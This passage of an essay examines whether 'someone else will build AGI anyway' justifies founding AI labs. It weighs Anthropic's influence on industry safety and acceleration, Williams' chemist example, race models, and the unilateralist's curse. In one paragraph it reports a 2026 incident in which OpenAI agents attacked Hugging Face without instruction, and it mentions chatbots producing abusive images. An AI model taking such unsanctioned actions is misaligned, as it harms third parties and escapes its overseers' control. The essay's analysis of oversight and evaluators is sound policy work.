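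Dario Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". A belief that AGI is inevitable can also help to make itself true, if enough people who hold it found labs. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that Amodei had in effect committed himself to racing by saying that others would go ahead regardless. By September Amodei was calling for companies and governments to slow the pace together, which would be pointless if nobody could affect it. He still thought a complete stop was infeasible, but someone can consistently believe both that AGI is certain to arrive and that people can affect when it does.

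It was much less obvious in 2015, when Altman relied on the claim, that someone would inevitably build AGI. He thought Y Combinator could attract many of the top 50 or so researchers in the field. If those 50 people mattered that much, whether AGI came soon was partly up to them. Musk's warning in January 2018 that everyone except Google was about to become irrelevant is also hard to reconcile with the argument. If he was right, "someone will build it" meant that Google would, and a government can regulate one company more easily than six.

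OpenAI's founders then helped create the situation they had described. ChatGPT set off a rush of investment, and people who had left OpenAI founded three more of today's frontier developers. Google might well have produced something similar without them, since its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and it had far more computing power. But before ChatGPT came out, Google seemed in no great hurry to release a chatbot. Without OpenAI, AGI would probably still be on its way, but perhaps more slowly and with fewer companies pursuing it.

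The cost of building AGI makes a delay easier to imagine than a permanent halt. In 2017 Sutskever believed that developers could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware, and labs now plan to spend far more. Most organisations cannot afford this. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power, so the number of people who could build a given system grows each year. This supports the claim that if one company held back, someone else would build AGI eventually. It gives much less support to the claim that they would build it nearly as soon, which the company would need to show to argue that its restraint would gain nothing.

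The Manhattan Project, which Altman has used as a comparison, offers a warning about this argument. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Germany had given up any serious attempt in 1942. When this became clear to the physicist Joseph Rotblat late in 1944, he left, but almost all of his colleagues stayed because by then they had other reasons to finish the bomb.

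In February 2016 Musk wrote that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". This is good advice for someone who wants to win, but anyone who follows it will nearly always believe that a competitor is about to build AGI, whether or not that is true.

### Who is the careful one?

Nearly every founder in this story has believed that their own lab would be the responsible one. On the day OpenAI launched, Musk told the staff that "we have right on our side". Altman reported that they were ready for DeepMind's counteroffers because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. (He had also just asked Musk about raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.)

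An outsider can learn very little from a founder's confidence that their lab is safer than the others, because a careless founder would probably express it too. Suppose that 95% of careful founders and 90% of careless ones would make this claim. An outsider who initially gave a founder a 50% chance of being careful would raise that to only about 51% after hearing it (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90)). If the leaders of six labs each think their own lab is the most careful, at least five of them are wrong. People who doubt that they should be trusted with AGI also rarely start companies to build it, so founders are likely to be unusually sure of themselves.

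Sincere concern for safety doesn't solve this problem. In January 2018 Brockman wrote an email that reads as a serious attempt to plan for it. He wanted OpenAI to put more effort into controlling AI and to avoid destroying the world in a close race. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. But he also believed that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. More than eight years later, OpenAI's chief scientist thought that no lab had solved alignment well enough to justify developing AI at full speed. Brockman also called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool". He meant that the company had to earn it, but a reputation for virtue also helps a lab recruit and raise money, which gives its leaders another reason to believe they are virtuous.

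The software researcher Andy Matuschak found a similar gap in Anthropic's founding argument. In *Anthropic*, he pointed out that *Core views* did not discuss the incentives of the company's founders, funders or employees, who would all be under great pressure to accelerate. He thought that any claim by Anthropic that it would resist this pressure needed a proper defence. Anthropic had admitted that working on AI might have biased its expectation of rapid progress, and the same bias could affect its view of who should be making that progress.

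Some of the best evidence about these leaders' character comes from people who worked with them, but those people have often disagreed or changed their minds. In the September 2017 email, Sutskever and Brockman praised Altman for acting as a counterbalance to Musk, but also questioned his motives. Two days later, according to a message quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Altman admitted that he had lost a lot of trust with them. Both went on working with him. In 2023 Sutskever voted with the board to remove Altman, then signed the employees' letter asking for his return. Sutskever reversed himself within a few days despite eight years' experience of Altman, so a regulator who has met Altman twice should be modest about judging his character.

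Insiders' criticisms can also be self-serving. Amodei had good access to OpenAI's leaders, which makes his loss of trust worth taking seriously, but he now competes with them. According to Business Today (2026), he is content to wait and see which company wins in the market and which wins over the public. Neither result would show which company is more careful, because customers mostly reward useful products and the public sees few of the decisions that matter.

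Musk's judgement of OpenAI looks less well informed. Under cross-examination he argued that the company couldn't be safe because it sought a profit. Asked about its "safety card", an informal name for the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, he replied, "Why would it be a card?" His own company, xAI, publishes a similar document called a model card. OpenAI's lawyer suggested that Musk worried more about safety when someone else was in charge. The lawyer had a professional interest in suggesting this, but xAI's history makes it hard to dismiss.

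What companies do is better evidence of how careful they are than what their founders believe, and outsiders can see how their products behave. xAI does badly by that test, since Grok has posted racist messages, made sexual images of adults without their consent and generated explicit images of children. A company that can't prevent fairly predictable misuse of a chatbot has given little reason to trust it with something more powerful, though these failures don't prove that xAI would mishandle AGI.

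Accidents during development may be more relevant to AGI, though they are harder to compare. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The difference in severity is only weak evidence that Anthropic is somewhat safer, because the public learns about most such incidents when a lab finds and discloses them. A lab that searches more thoroughly may therefore appear more dangerous. A fair comparison would need outside investigators with the same access to every lab.

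Decisions in which a company gives up money or power are also useful evidence of how careful it is, and by that measure Anthropic has a better record than most, despite dropping its promise to pause. Anthropic is probably more careful than xAI. It is much harder to say by how much, or whether the difference would last once AGI is close and billions of dollars depend on being first. In the example with invented numbers, whether joining does any good depends on the size of that difference.

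Musk told Sutskever and Brockman that he did not want to control AGI. They replied in 2017 that his intentions might change as the company made progress, and that it should be set up so that nobody could become a dictator. This is better than looking for the most virtuous leader, because it doesn't depend on judging anyone's intentions and it allows for changes of leadership. OpenAI's founders feared Google's AGI because they feared Hassabis, but he stopped running Google DeepMind in August 2026, before anyone had built AGI. A careful leader can be replaced just as easily. An outsider comparing labs should therefore ask who could stop the chief executive, and whether those people have ever done so. OpenAI's board tried in 2023 and failed within days.

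### George the chemist

Philosophers were debating the argument that "someone else will do it anyway" long before AI labs existed. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist in poor health who has small children and can't find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague tells him that if he refuses, the research will continue and the job will go to someone with no scruples, who will probably push the work along faster.

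A utilitarian, who judges actions by their consequences, will probably tell George to take the job, because his family will be better off and the weapons will arrive a little later. Williams objected that people are especially responsible for what they themselves do, and that they can't treat their deepest commitments as one more item in a calculation without losing their integrity. On this view, even a perfect argument that AGI would be safer with Anthropic in the race might not settle what someone who thinks AGI is dangerous should do.

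Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". In one example, a hundred armed bandits enter a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, and each bandit steals one bowl of a hundred beans. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. The villagers all go hungry as before, but none of them can notice what any one bandit has done. Glover concluded that a share of a large harm counts even when it is too small to notice. He also warned that people who say they make no difference often overlook side effects, such as the example they set. But he gave consequences more weight than Williams did, and was wary of people who refuse to take part mainly to keep their own hands clean.

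Founding an AI lab differs from both cases. George would fill a vacancy, which keeps a more zealous chemist out of the job. Hassabis kept running DeepMind after Altman and Musk founded OpenAI, so the world had two labs trying to build AGI instead of one. George can also do good by working slowly, whereas a lab that works slowly falls behind and, by its leaders' own reasoning, loses its influence. George therefore has a stronger argument for taking the job than a founder has for starting a new lab.

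The bandits' excuse doesn't fit the labs either, because there are only a few labs and each makes a visible difference. If a leading lab stopped, everybody in the industry would notice, and some other labs might stop too. But Glover's example does capture one danger, which is that every bandit can give the same excuse and the villagers still go without lunch.

AGI might save the lives of many of the people it puts at risk, while George's weapons and the bandits' theft offer nothing to the people they harm. This difference favours the builders, because a founder who believes AGI could do this may have a good reason to build it even if nobody else would. That reason depends on the benefit, so the founder should be able to defend the risk without pointing to someone worse.

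George's position is closer to that of a researcher offered a job at an existing lab. Some researchers refuse to go on. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), quoting *The New York Times*, reported that an Anthropic employee had resigned over safety days before Amodei's September essay. The lab could presumably find someone else to do most of that person's work, but the most sought-after researchers are harder to replace. In 2016 Brockman described Ian Goodfellow as one of the two best scientists in the field whom OpenAI had not yet hired, and expected Google to fight to keep him. Labs pay such people millions of dollars because they don't think anyone else would do the job as well, so a researcher who accepts the money can hardly claim to be easy to replace.

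## Whether careful developers have made the field safer or faster

The case for founding a new lab, rather than joining an existing one, depends heavily on the premise that a careful developer improves the outcome more than it speeds up the race. Anthropic is the best test because its founders set out to make the whole industry safer, and it has become one of the leading labs. Other labs have copied some of its safety practices, but they have also hurried to keep up with it.

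### How a race to the top works

In November 2026, Amodei described how a careful developer could make the field safer. The company publishes its safety methods, so competitors can use them. Its responsible practices attract talented people, and competitors adopt the same practices to avoid losing recruits. It also publishes detailed analyses of risk, which help the public oversee the industry. Amodei's theory was that these effects would make the overall risk from AI lower than if Anthropic did not exist, and he thinks the company's record supports it.

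Most of his evidence comes from recruitment. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few candidates have done this, other companies become much more interested in X "almost without fail". Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

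This is believable because labs compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But Amodei doesn't name the companies or give an example of X, and a candidate may flatter a new employer. He also accepts that the leading company speeds up the field, even though he doesn't want Anthropic to rush to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, put more emphasis on cost when he spoke to Robert Wiblin in July 2025. He thinks a frontier company should find safety measures cheap enough for competitors to adopt without falling behind. His model is Open Philanthropy's work on farm animals, in which campaigners it funded asked food companies to buy only cage-free eggs. Many companies agreed after fairly small protests because the change was affordable. Karnofsky put compliance with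 the pledges at about 50%, "maybe more". He counted this as a great success, but having half the labs follow a safety measure might not be enough.

### Which practices spread, and why

Anthropic's clearest claim to have influenced other developers rests on its scaling policy, which was the first of its kind when it came out in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind did in May 2024. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR counts twelve companies that have published such a policy.

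Governments were also pushing labs to publish safety policies. Britain asked leading labs for theirs before its AI summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, and four more joined them later. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline. Diplomatic pressure would explain this timing at least as well as competition for recruits would.

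The idea also came partly from outside the labs. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that he and METR developed it in 2023, before he worked at Anthropic, and then pitched it to companies. They could have done this even if Anthropic had never existed, but they needed a company to adopt it first. Karnofsky has found that policymakers care a great deal about whether a safety practice would slow the industry down, so it is much easier to require something that companies already do.

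California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish plans of this kind, and Williams and Freund describe the companies' policies as a foundation for those rules. But in *Anthropic Against Itself*, Anton Leicht suspects that California's law would have passed without Anthropic's support, and points out that the company's attempt at a compromise on an earlier bill failed. A company that adopts a policy today may be doing so only because the law requires it.

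Six of the twenty companies that made the Seoul promise, including Mistral in France and Zhipu in China, had published no framework when METR compiled *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Companies can also copy the weaknesses in each other's policies. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception in its policy for when competitors are careless, and OpenAI adopted a similar one in April 2025. OpenAI may not have got the idea from Anthropic, since METR had suggested such clauses in 2023. But Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

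They are more hopeful about another clause in the amended policy. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor that has more effective safeguards, provided the cost is comparable. If Anthropic keeps that promise, a competitor could also lead it to strengthen its safeguards.

Filters against biological weapons are a more practical example. Anthropic built classifiers, programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, and made them part of its stricter protections in May 2025. Anthropic says some other companies have since introduced similar ones. OpenAI did so that July. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would never have made its models so hard to misuse for biological weapons without its scaling policy, because the work needed help from teams across the company that had other priorities. He is unsure whether it was worth the effort. OpenAI's models were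 also getting better at biology around the same time, so OpenAI might have added filters without Anthropic's example.

Other practices that people associate with Anthropic began elsewhere. Researchers at Google, including Timnit Gebru, proposed model cards in 2018. OpenAI published a long safety report on GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before Anthropic published its first detailed report on a Claude model. Competition has not made such reports universal. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a report and did not publish one until the next month.

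Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, has a similarly mixed history. Chris Olah worked on it at Google and OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. In October 2023 Anthropic showed how to break a small language model's activity down into patterns that people could understand. In May 2024 it showed that the method also worked on a large commercial model, which probably encouraged OpenAI to apply a similar method to GPT-4 in June and Google DeepMind to release tools of this kind for its own models in July. But independent researchers had published nearly the same method in September 2023, a few weeks before Anthropic's first paper, so developing it didn't require a frontier lab, though testing it on the largest models did.

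### Outside evaluators

The fastest apparent response to Anthropic came in September 2026, after Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Altman responded with the same pledge on 12 September. Musk, Hassabis and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, soon made statements too. Less than a week later, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that cited all five men's statements and urged every frontier company to follow through.

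What followed was less impressive. By mid-October Anthropic had started to give a METR team this access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz was glad and thought OpenAI had chosen good assessors, but he judged that the agreements fell short of employee-level access. OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge, and presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

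The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had given labs another reason to give outside evaluators access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. The point about timing is sound, though Apollo had an interest in making it, since it was then preparing to become an embedded evaluator and later became one of OpenAI's four assessors.

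The speed of the pledges is good evidence that one company's public commitment can put pressure on others, but weaker evidence that the pressure lasts once those companies have to give outsiders access to their systems.

It is also unclear how much evaluators will improve safety. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) rejects Amodei's comparison of evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, because banks accept supervisors only when governments insist. He expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the lab staff they work beside to end up applying for jobs at the lab. He compares them instead to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. To prevent some of this, the signatories of the open letter want evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the lab and no payment that depends on their findings.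 These conditions would help, but they would not close the pay gap or stop a lab from ending the arrangement.

### The case that they sped AI up

Some people in the AI safety community think these gains are tiny compared with the harm that Anthropic's founders did by accelerating AI. They point first to the work that several of the founders did on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI.

According to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale up its language models as fast as possible but delay releasing them, so that a long lead would give it time to make them safe. He proposed training GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when a few dozen chips counted as large-scale. Some colleagues preferred smaller steps. In June 2020 OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers. Amodei did not control the release, and a lead gives developers time for safety work only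 if the people who want that time can delay release.

The founders also published much of what they learned, including the scaling laws, which competitors could use to estimate what they would gain from more computing power. Hao reports that after GPT-3, DeepMind put more resources into language models, and Jeff Dean urged Google's research division to pool its computing power for one giant model. Google's leaders didn't follow Dean's advice until ChatGPT alarmed them. So GPT-3 got researchers' attention, but most executives didn't change how much they were willing to spend until ChatGPT became popular.

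Rumours of an Anthropic chatbot may have brought the release of ChatGPT forward by three or four months. Altman heard the rumours in November 2022 and told his staff to get a chatbot out as quickly as possible, according to a Reuters story that Inside Retail reprinted in June 2026. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later, though it had been considering a launch alongside GPT-4 in March 2023.

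Anthropic had held Claude back that year, partly to avoid setting off a race. The rumour that Claude existed was enough to make OpenAI hurry. A careful company can therefore speed up its competitors without releasing anything, and holding back a finished model may do little good if others know about it.

Since then Anthropic has often set the pace itself. In 2023 it told potential investors it planned to spend a billion dollars on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. In October 2024 it was the first major lab to offer a model that could operate a computer by itself, moving the cursor and clicking buttons. A year later, an update to its programming tool, Claude Code, put the company ahead of OpenAI with many business customers.

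OpenAI's response shows how strong this kind of pressure can be. In March 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told staff that Anthropic's gains should be a "wake-up call", according to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*. OpenAI dropped its video generator, Sora, put more resources into its own programming tool, and moved towards business software and AI agents, where Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) described it as "playing catch-up". Competition over programming tools matters more for AGI than competition over video would, because labs use the same tools to speed up their research.

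OpenAI and Anthropic have influenced each other. Reuters reported that in late 2024 Amodei moved researchers to work on models that reason step by step after he saw OpenAI succeed with them. Without Anthropic, OpenAI would have had one fewer competitor to fear, and its work would have inspired one fewer lab.

The race to the top and the race to build AGI both depend on companies matching whatever wins their rivals recruits and customers. A better model usually wins more of them than a better safety policy. OpenAI rearranged its business after Anthropic built a better programming tool, but when Anthropic offered evaluators full access, OpenAI signed agreements that gave them less. These are only two examples, and OpenAI may still expand the evaluators' access, but the pattern is what one would expect from companies that need revenue to pay for computing power.

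### Would the others have waited?

Karnofsky's main reply is that AI would have moved almost as fast without the careful developers. He asked Wiblin to imagine that everyone who shares his worries about AI stayed away from companies that build it. He thought progress would slow slightly because fewer talented people would be working on it. But the remaining companies would take the investment and hire much of the talent, and they would include people who don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. Karnofsky would like AI to move more slowly, but he thinks this slowdown would make the world less safe.

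He has strong personal reasons to believe this, since he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and he told Wiblin that he was "not exactly a neutral party". Still, his prediction is reasonable for 2025, when several rich companies were already racing. It is much less convincing for 2019 or 2020, when Google had the technology and the money but its leaders declined to build one giant model. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for the technology without a clear idea of what it would be good for. A company may add little speed by joining an established race, but its founders may have added a good deal earlier if they helped to start that race.

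Another reply is that faster progress in the early years made later progress safer. If nobody had built large language models until 2030, chips would still have kept improving, and developers could have gone suddenly from weak models to very powerful ones, giving society little time to adapt. People in the field call the unused computing power that builds up in such a delay a "hardware overhang". Paul Christiano, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, believes in hindsight that the effect was real. He guesses that avoiding the overhang was worth more than all the extra safety research that slower progress would have allowed.

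Critics answer that demand affects supply. Once large models proved useful, companies ordered far more chips, and Nvidia and its suppliers expanded production. Altman, who had argued that an early start would reduce the overhang, later sought enormous investments in new chip factories. Building models early probably used up some spare computing power, but it also helped create much more. Christiano's comparison is also hard to check, because nobody knows what safety researchers would have discovered in those extra years.

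Joe Carlsmith (2025) gives a more hesitant defence in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, written as he moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He expects Anthropic to do more good than harm, because a frontier company is unusually well placed to study dangerous behaviour in advanced models, share evidence of it and support regulation. But he is "less sure than I'd like to be". He puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity's future at 10% or more, and thinks Anthropic could play an important part in that.

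Carlsmith was joining the company and chose to accept shares in it, so he has a conflict of interest too, which he discusses at length. But someone who only wanted to justify a new job would hardly have conceded so much. He also thinks that the benefits of AI, such as new medicines, don't currently justify the risk of building superintelligence, and that the only good justification is that someone else may build it anyway. His defence of Anthropic therefore depends on its effect on the rest of the field.

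### Can a company at the frontier stay careful?

Another objection is that only companies that maximise profit can stay at the frontier, whatever their founders want. Training a leading model costs billions of dollars, and investors and cloud companies will pay only if they expect a return. If they believed a lab might withhold a finished model for the good of humanity, they would fund one that wouldn't. On this view, a careful lab must either behave like its competitors or fall behind, and it doesn't make the field safer in either case.

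The events of November 2023 support this objection. When OpenAI's board removed Altman, Microsoft offered jobs to him and his staff, and he was back within days. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause also fits the objection.

Karnofsky told Wiblin that he had a similar worry a few years earlier, when he was not sure that a company could compete at the frontier and still put safety first. He now thinks Anthropic does both, though "this may not last". Some of Anthropic's decisions, such as its refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude, also count against the objection. Investors have no reason to oppose safety work that makes a model more reliable, because customers want reliable models.

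So the objection seems too strong as a claim about everything a lab does, but it is more convincing about decisions that could make a lab lose its place at the frontier. Karnofsky's strategy mostly avoids such decisions by looking for measures that place little burden on a lab. Carlsmith is also wary of any case for Anthropic that relies on it making sacrifices that would cripple its business. Neither gives much reason to expect the race to the top to spread burdensome safeguards, and so far it hasn't. Karnofsky writes that no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under defined conditions.

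Leicht also thinks Anthropic's political activity undermines its promise to inform the world, by making its warnings less credible. He accepts that Anthropic must build frontier models to stay relevant. He thinks a frontier lab is one of very few organisations that can credibly raise the alarm after a near miss, because it can see how people use its models and usually has a commercial reason not to exaggerate their dangers. But Anthropic supported California's transparency law, and its co-founder Jack Clark spoke of using what transparency revealed to argue for further rules. When Anthropic then reported that spies had used Claude Code to hack into computer systems, some critics saw the report as part of a campaign.

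Leicht thinks those suspicions were exaggerated but still make Anthropic's warnings less useful. He recommends that the company do less politics and focus on providing evidence, because other people can campaign but few can see inside a frontier lab. Competition makes providing evidence harder, since research papers can reveal a lab's methods and usage data can show competitors which customers to pursue.

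Outside evaluators could solve part of this problem. If METR rather than Anthropic reports a danger, opponents can't so easily dismiss the report as lobbying, and METR can describe its conclusions without publishing commercial secrets. This works only if the public considers METR independent. Karpf cites critics who don't, partly because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. But if evaluators had reliable access to every lab, the world would depend less on a careful company at the frontier for information about dangers.

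### Comparing the field with and without Anthropic

To settle the question, someone would have to estimate how much later today's models would have arrived without Anthropic, which safety practices other companies would have adopted anyway, and what Anthropic's staff and investors would have done instead. They would also have to weigh any time lost against any safety practices gained on a common scale.

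The estimates of time alone vary enormously. Reuters' account suggests that Anthropic brought ChatGPT forward by three or four months. Some critics think OpenAI shortened the wait for such a product by several years, and that Anthropic's future founders deserve much of the blame. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each year of delay would have cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. Three and a half months would then be worth

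3.5 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.3 percentage points.

Anthropic's influence on other labs could plausibly have reduced the risk by that much. But if the speed-up was three years, that influence would have to have reduced the risk by three points, which is a lot to expect from scaling policies and filters. The value of a year is also a guess, and Christiano would say that an extra year in 2020 did more harm than good if it led to a bigger jump later.

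The two figures also measure the effects of different decisions. The longer one mostly concerns what Amodei and his colleagues did at OpenAI, before they founded Anthropic. Someone could think they scaled up GPT-3 too quickly and still think that, by 2021, founding a more careful competitor was the best choice left.

When Carlsmith informally imagines today's industry without Anthropic, he feels worse about it. But he warns that simply removing Anthropic is misleading, because its staff would be working somewhere else. Hundreds of people who care about safety might be spread across OpenAI, Google, universities and governments. OpenAI might have been more careful if Amodei's group had stayed, or the group might have made OpenAI more powerful and lost every argument about safety. Carlsmith sees having so many of these people in one company as a possible reason to think Anthropic does harm overall.

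Some smaller claims are testable. Labs could ask candidates who turn down job offers why they did so and publish the answers, which would show how often recruits favor labs for their safety practices. Researchers could also check whether labs adopt a practice soon after a competitor does, or only when a law or summit deadline approaches. This would help separate Anthropic's influence from that of governments, but it would not show how much the practice reduced risk.

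Anthropic's defenders also expect much of its benefit to come later. Karnofsky and Carlsmith hope that the company will use powerful AI to speed up safety research and raise the alarm at the right moment. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when it should drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

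## What happens when every developer reasons the same way

Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese lab DeepSeek, writes kernels, the low-level programs that make AI models run quickly on chips. He expects AI to match him at this work within a year. In September 2026 he wrote on his blog that if he slacked off or sabotaged a training run, other companies' models would still improve and end his career, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

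Liu also gave a reason similar to that of OpenAI's founders. He wants everyone to have cheap, open access to the best AI, and he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He wrote that Anthropic controlling AGI would be as serious, "to put it dramatically", as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, calls the comparison abhorrent, but reports that most comments from China's tech communities supported him. 박 (2026), in *中 딥시크 개발자 "엔트로픽 AI 장악은 히틀러가 원폭 선점하는 격*, reports that the post had more than 100,000 views within two days. Liu then added that criticising Anthropic had not been his main purpose and that he spoke only for himself.

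Amodei wants democracies to lead because he fears what an authoritarian China would do with AGI. Liu works for a Chinese lab partly because he fears what Anthropic would do with it. Each man's work gives the other more reason to worry, even if both are sensible and sincere. In the five premises of the "better us than them" argument, other developers' behaviour is a fact that one developer has to respond to. But if the others accept the same argument, they are responding too, and each developer's own decisions help create the race it takes for granted.

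### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of such a race. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, there is an 80% chance that the AI works and a 20% chance of disaster.

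A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, so *µ* measures how much skill can matter compared with recklessness.

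Suppose there are two teams, *e* and *µ* are both 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. Both start at a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. But it already had a 50% chance of winning and would now win slightly less safely, which costs it 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The cut pays, so the team makes it, and the other team does the same. With *n* teams, further cuts stop paying when the safety level reaches

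*µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*) = 1 ÷ (1 × 2) = 0.5.

Each team still has a 50% chance of winning, but the risk of disaster has risen from 20% to 50%.

The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| What each team knows | *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | *µ* = 2, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% | 19% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% | 23% |

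The race is more dangerous in all three columns when teams know more. In the middle column, teams that know nothing take no risks, because a small cut in safety probably wouldn't change who wins. If they can see each other's capability, the leader knows how far ahead it is. A quarter of the time it leads by more than one point and can stay completely safe, since its rival couldn't overtake it even by dropping every precaution. If it leads by only 0.2 points, it has to cut its safety level to 0.2 to deter the rival from trying to overtake it, and so runs an 80% risk of disaster. The risk averages 42% over all possible leads.

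OpenAI's rush to release ChatGPT after Altman heard rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic looks like a real case of this. It is only one case, and the model applies only to information about capability. Teams that learned more about making AI safe, or about whether a rival was keeping a promise, might well be more careful.

The effect of enmity is easier to predict. Halving it cuts the risk from 42% to 23% when *µ* is 2 and the teams know each other's capabilities. At full enmity, adding a third team raises the risk to 53%, and having five teams raises it to 67%. More teams mean more danger except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. A larger field can then be safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

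So a founder who starts a third lab to make AI safer would have to do enough good to offset 11 percentage points of extra risk. The model may underestimate such a founder, because all its teams have the same values and end up only as careful as the competition allows. But Anthropic reasoned much like one of these teams when it dropped its promise to pause, arguing that less careful developers would otherwise set the pace.

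### The unilateralist's curse

Developers can also do harm without knowingly taking any risk. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group of people who all want only the common good and can each take a step that affects everyone. If each of them acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best for the group, because only the most optimistic person has to go ahead. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

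Suppose that a new kind of AI is in fact unsafe, and that five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41,

or 41%, even though each developer gets such judgements right nine times out of ten.

Real labs' judgements are not independent, because researchers move between labs and the labs use similar training methods and some of the same outside evaluators. If all five developers always reached the same judgement, the chance of a mistaken launch would be only 10%. If they shared a judgement half the time and otherwise judged independently, it would be about 25%.

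Correlated judgements make it less useful to require agreement among developers, though. Suppose a developer could go ahead only if at least three of the five thought the system was safe. This rule would reduce the chance of a mistaken launch from 41% to less than 1% if their judgements were independent, but it wouldn't help if their judgements were identical, because all five would make the same mistake. Commercial pressure probably makes this worse, since it gives every lab a reason to err in the same direction.

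Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares the problem to the winner's curse at auctions. The winning bidder may have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Experienced bidders allow for this by bidding lower, and a developer who alone believes a system is safe should likewise become less confident. The "better us than them" argument works against this caution, because a developer who expects a careless rival to launch soon has a reason to go first despite its doubts.

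Deferring to the group would also stop people from doing good things that most of their peers wrongly oppose. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors admit that history doesn't clearly support their principle. This is a good objection to applying the principle everywhere, but it is weaker for superintelligence, because a mistake there might be permanent, while an inventor whose machine fails can usually try again.

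The same arithmetic can also work in favour of safety. Rendall and colleagues argue that if one state finds a way to align AI and shares it, others will probably adopt it, since no state wants its rivals to lose control. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If five labs each had an independent 10% chance of finding a solution and would share it, there would be a 41% chance that all five got one. Sharing would be harder if the solution also made AI more capable, because a lab would be giving away part of its lead.

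### A catastrophe that both sides share

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025, Tan (2026) argues that a larger danger may make no difference to how careful developers are in a race to AGI.

In the model, two players each decide whether to deploy AGI first. The AGI is worth *V*, and *π* is the chance that it does what its makers intend. If it doesn't, a catastrophe costs each player *D*. The leader pays *I* to deploy the AGI, and the follower gets a share *S* of its value. Their expected payoffs are

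Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

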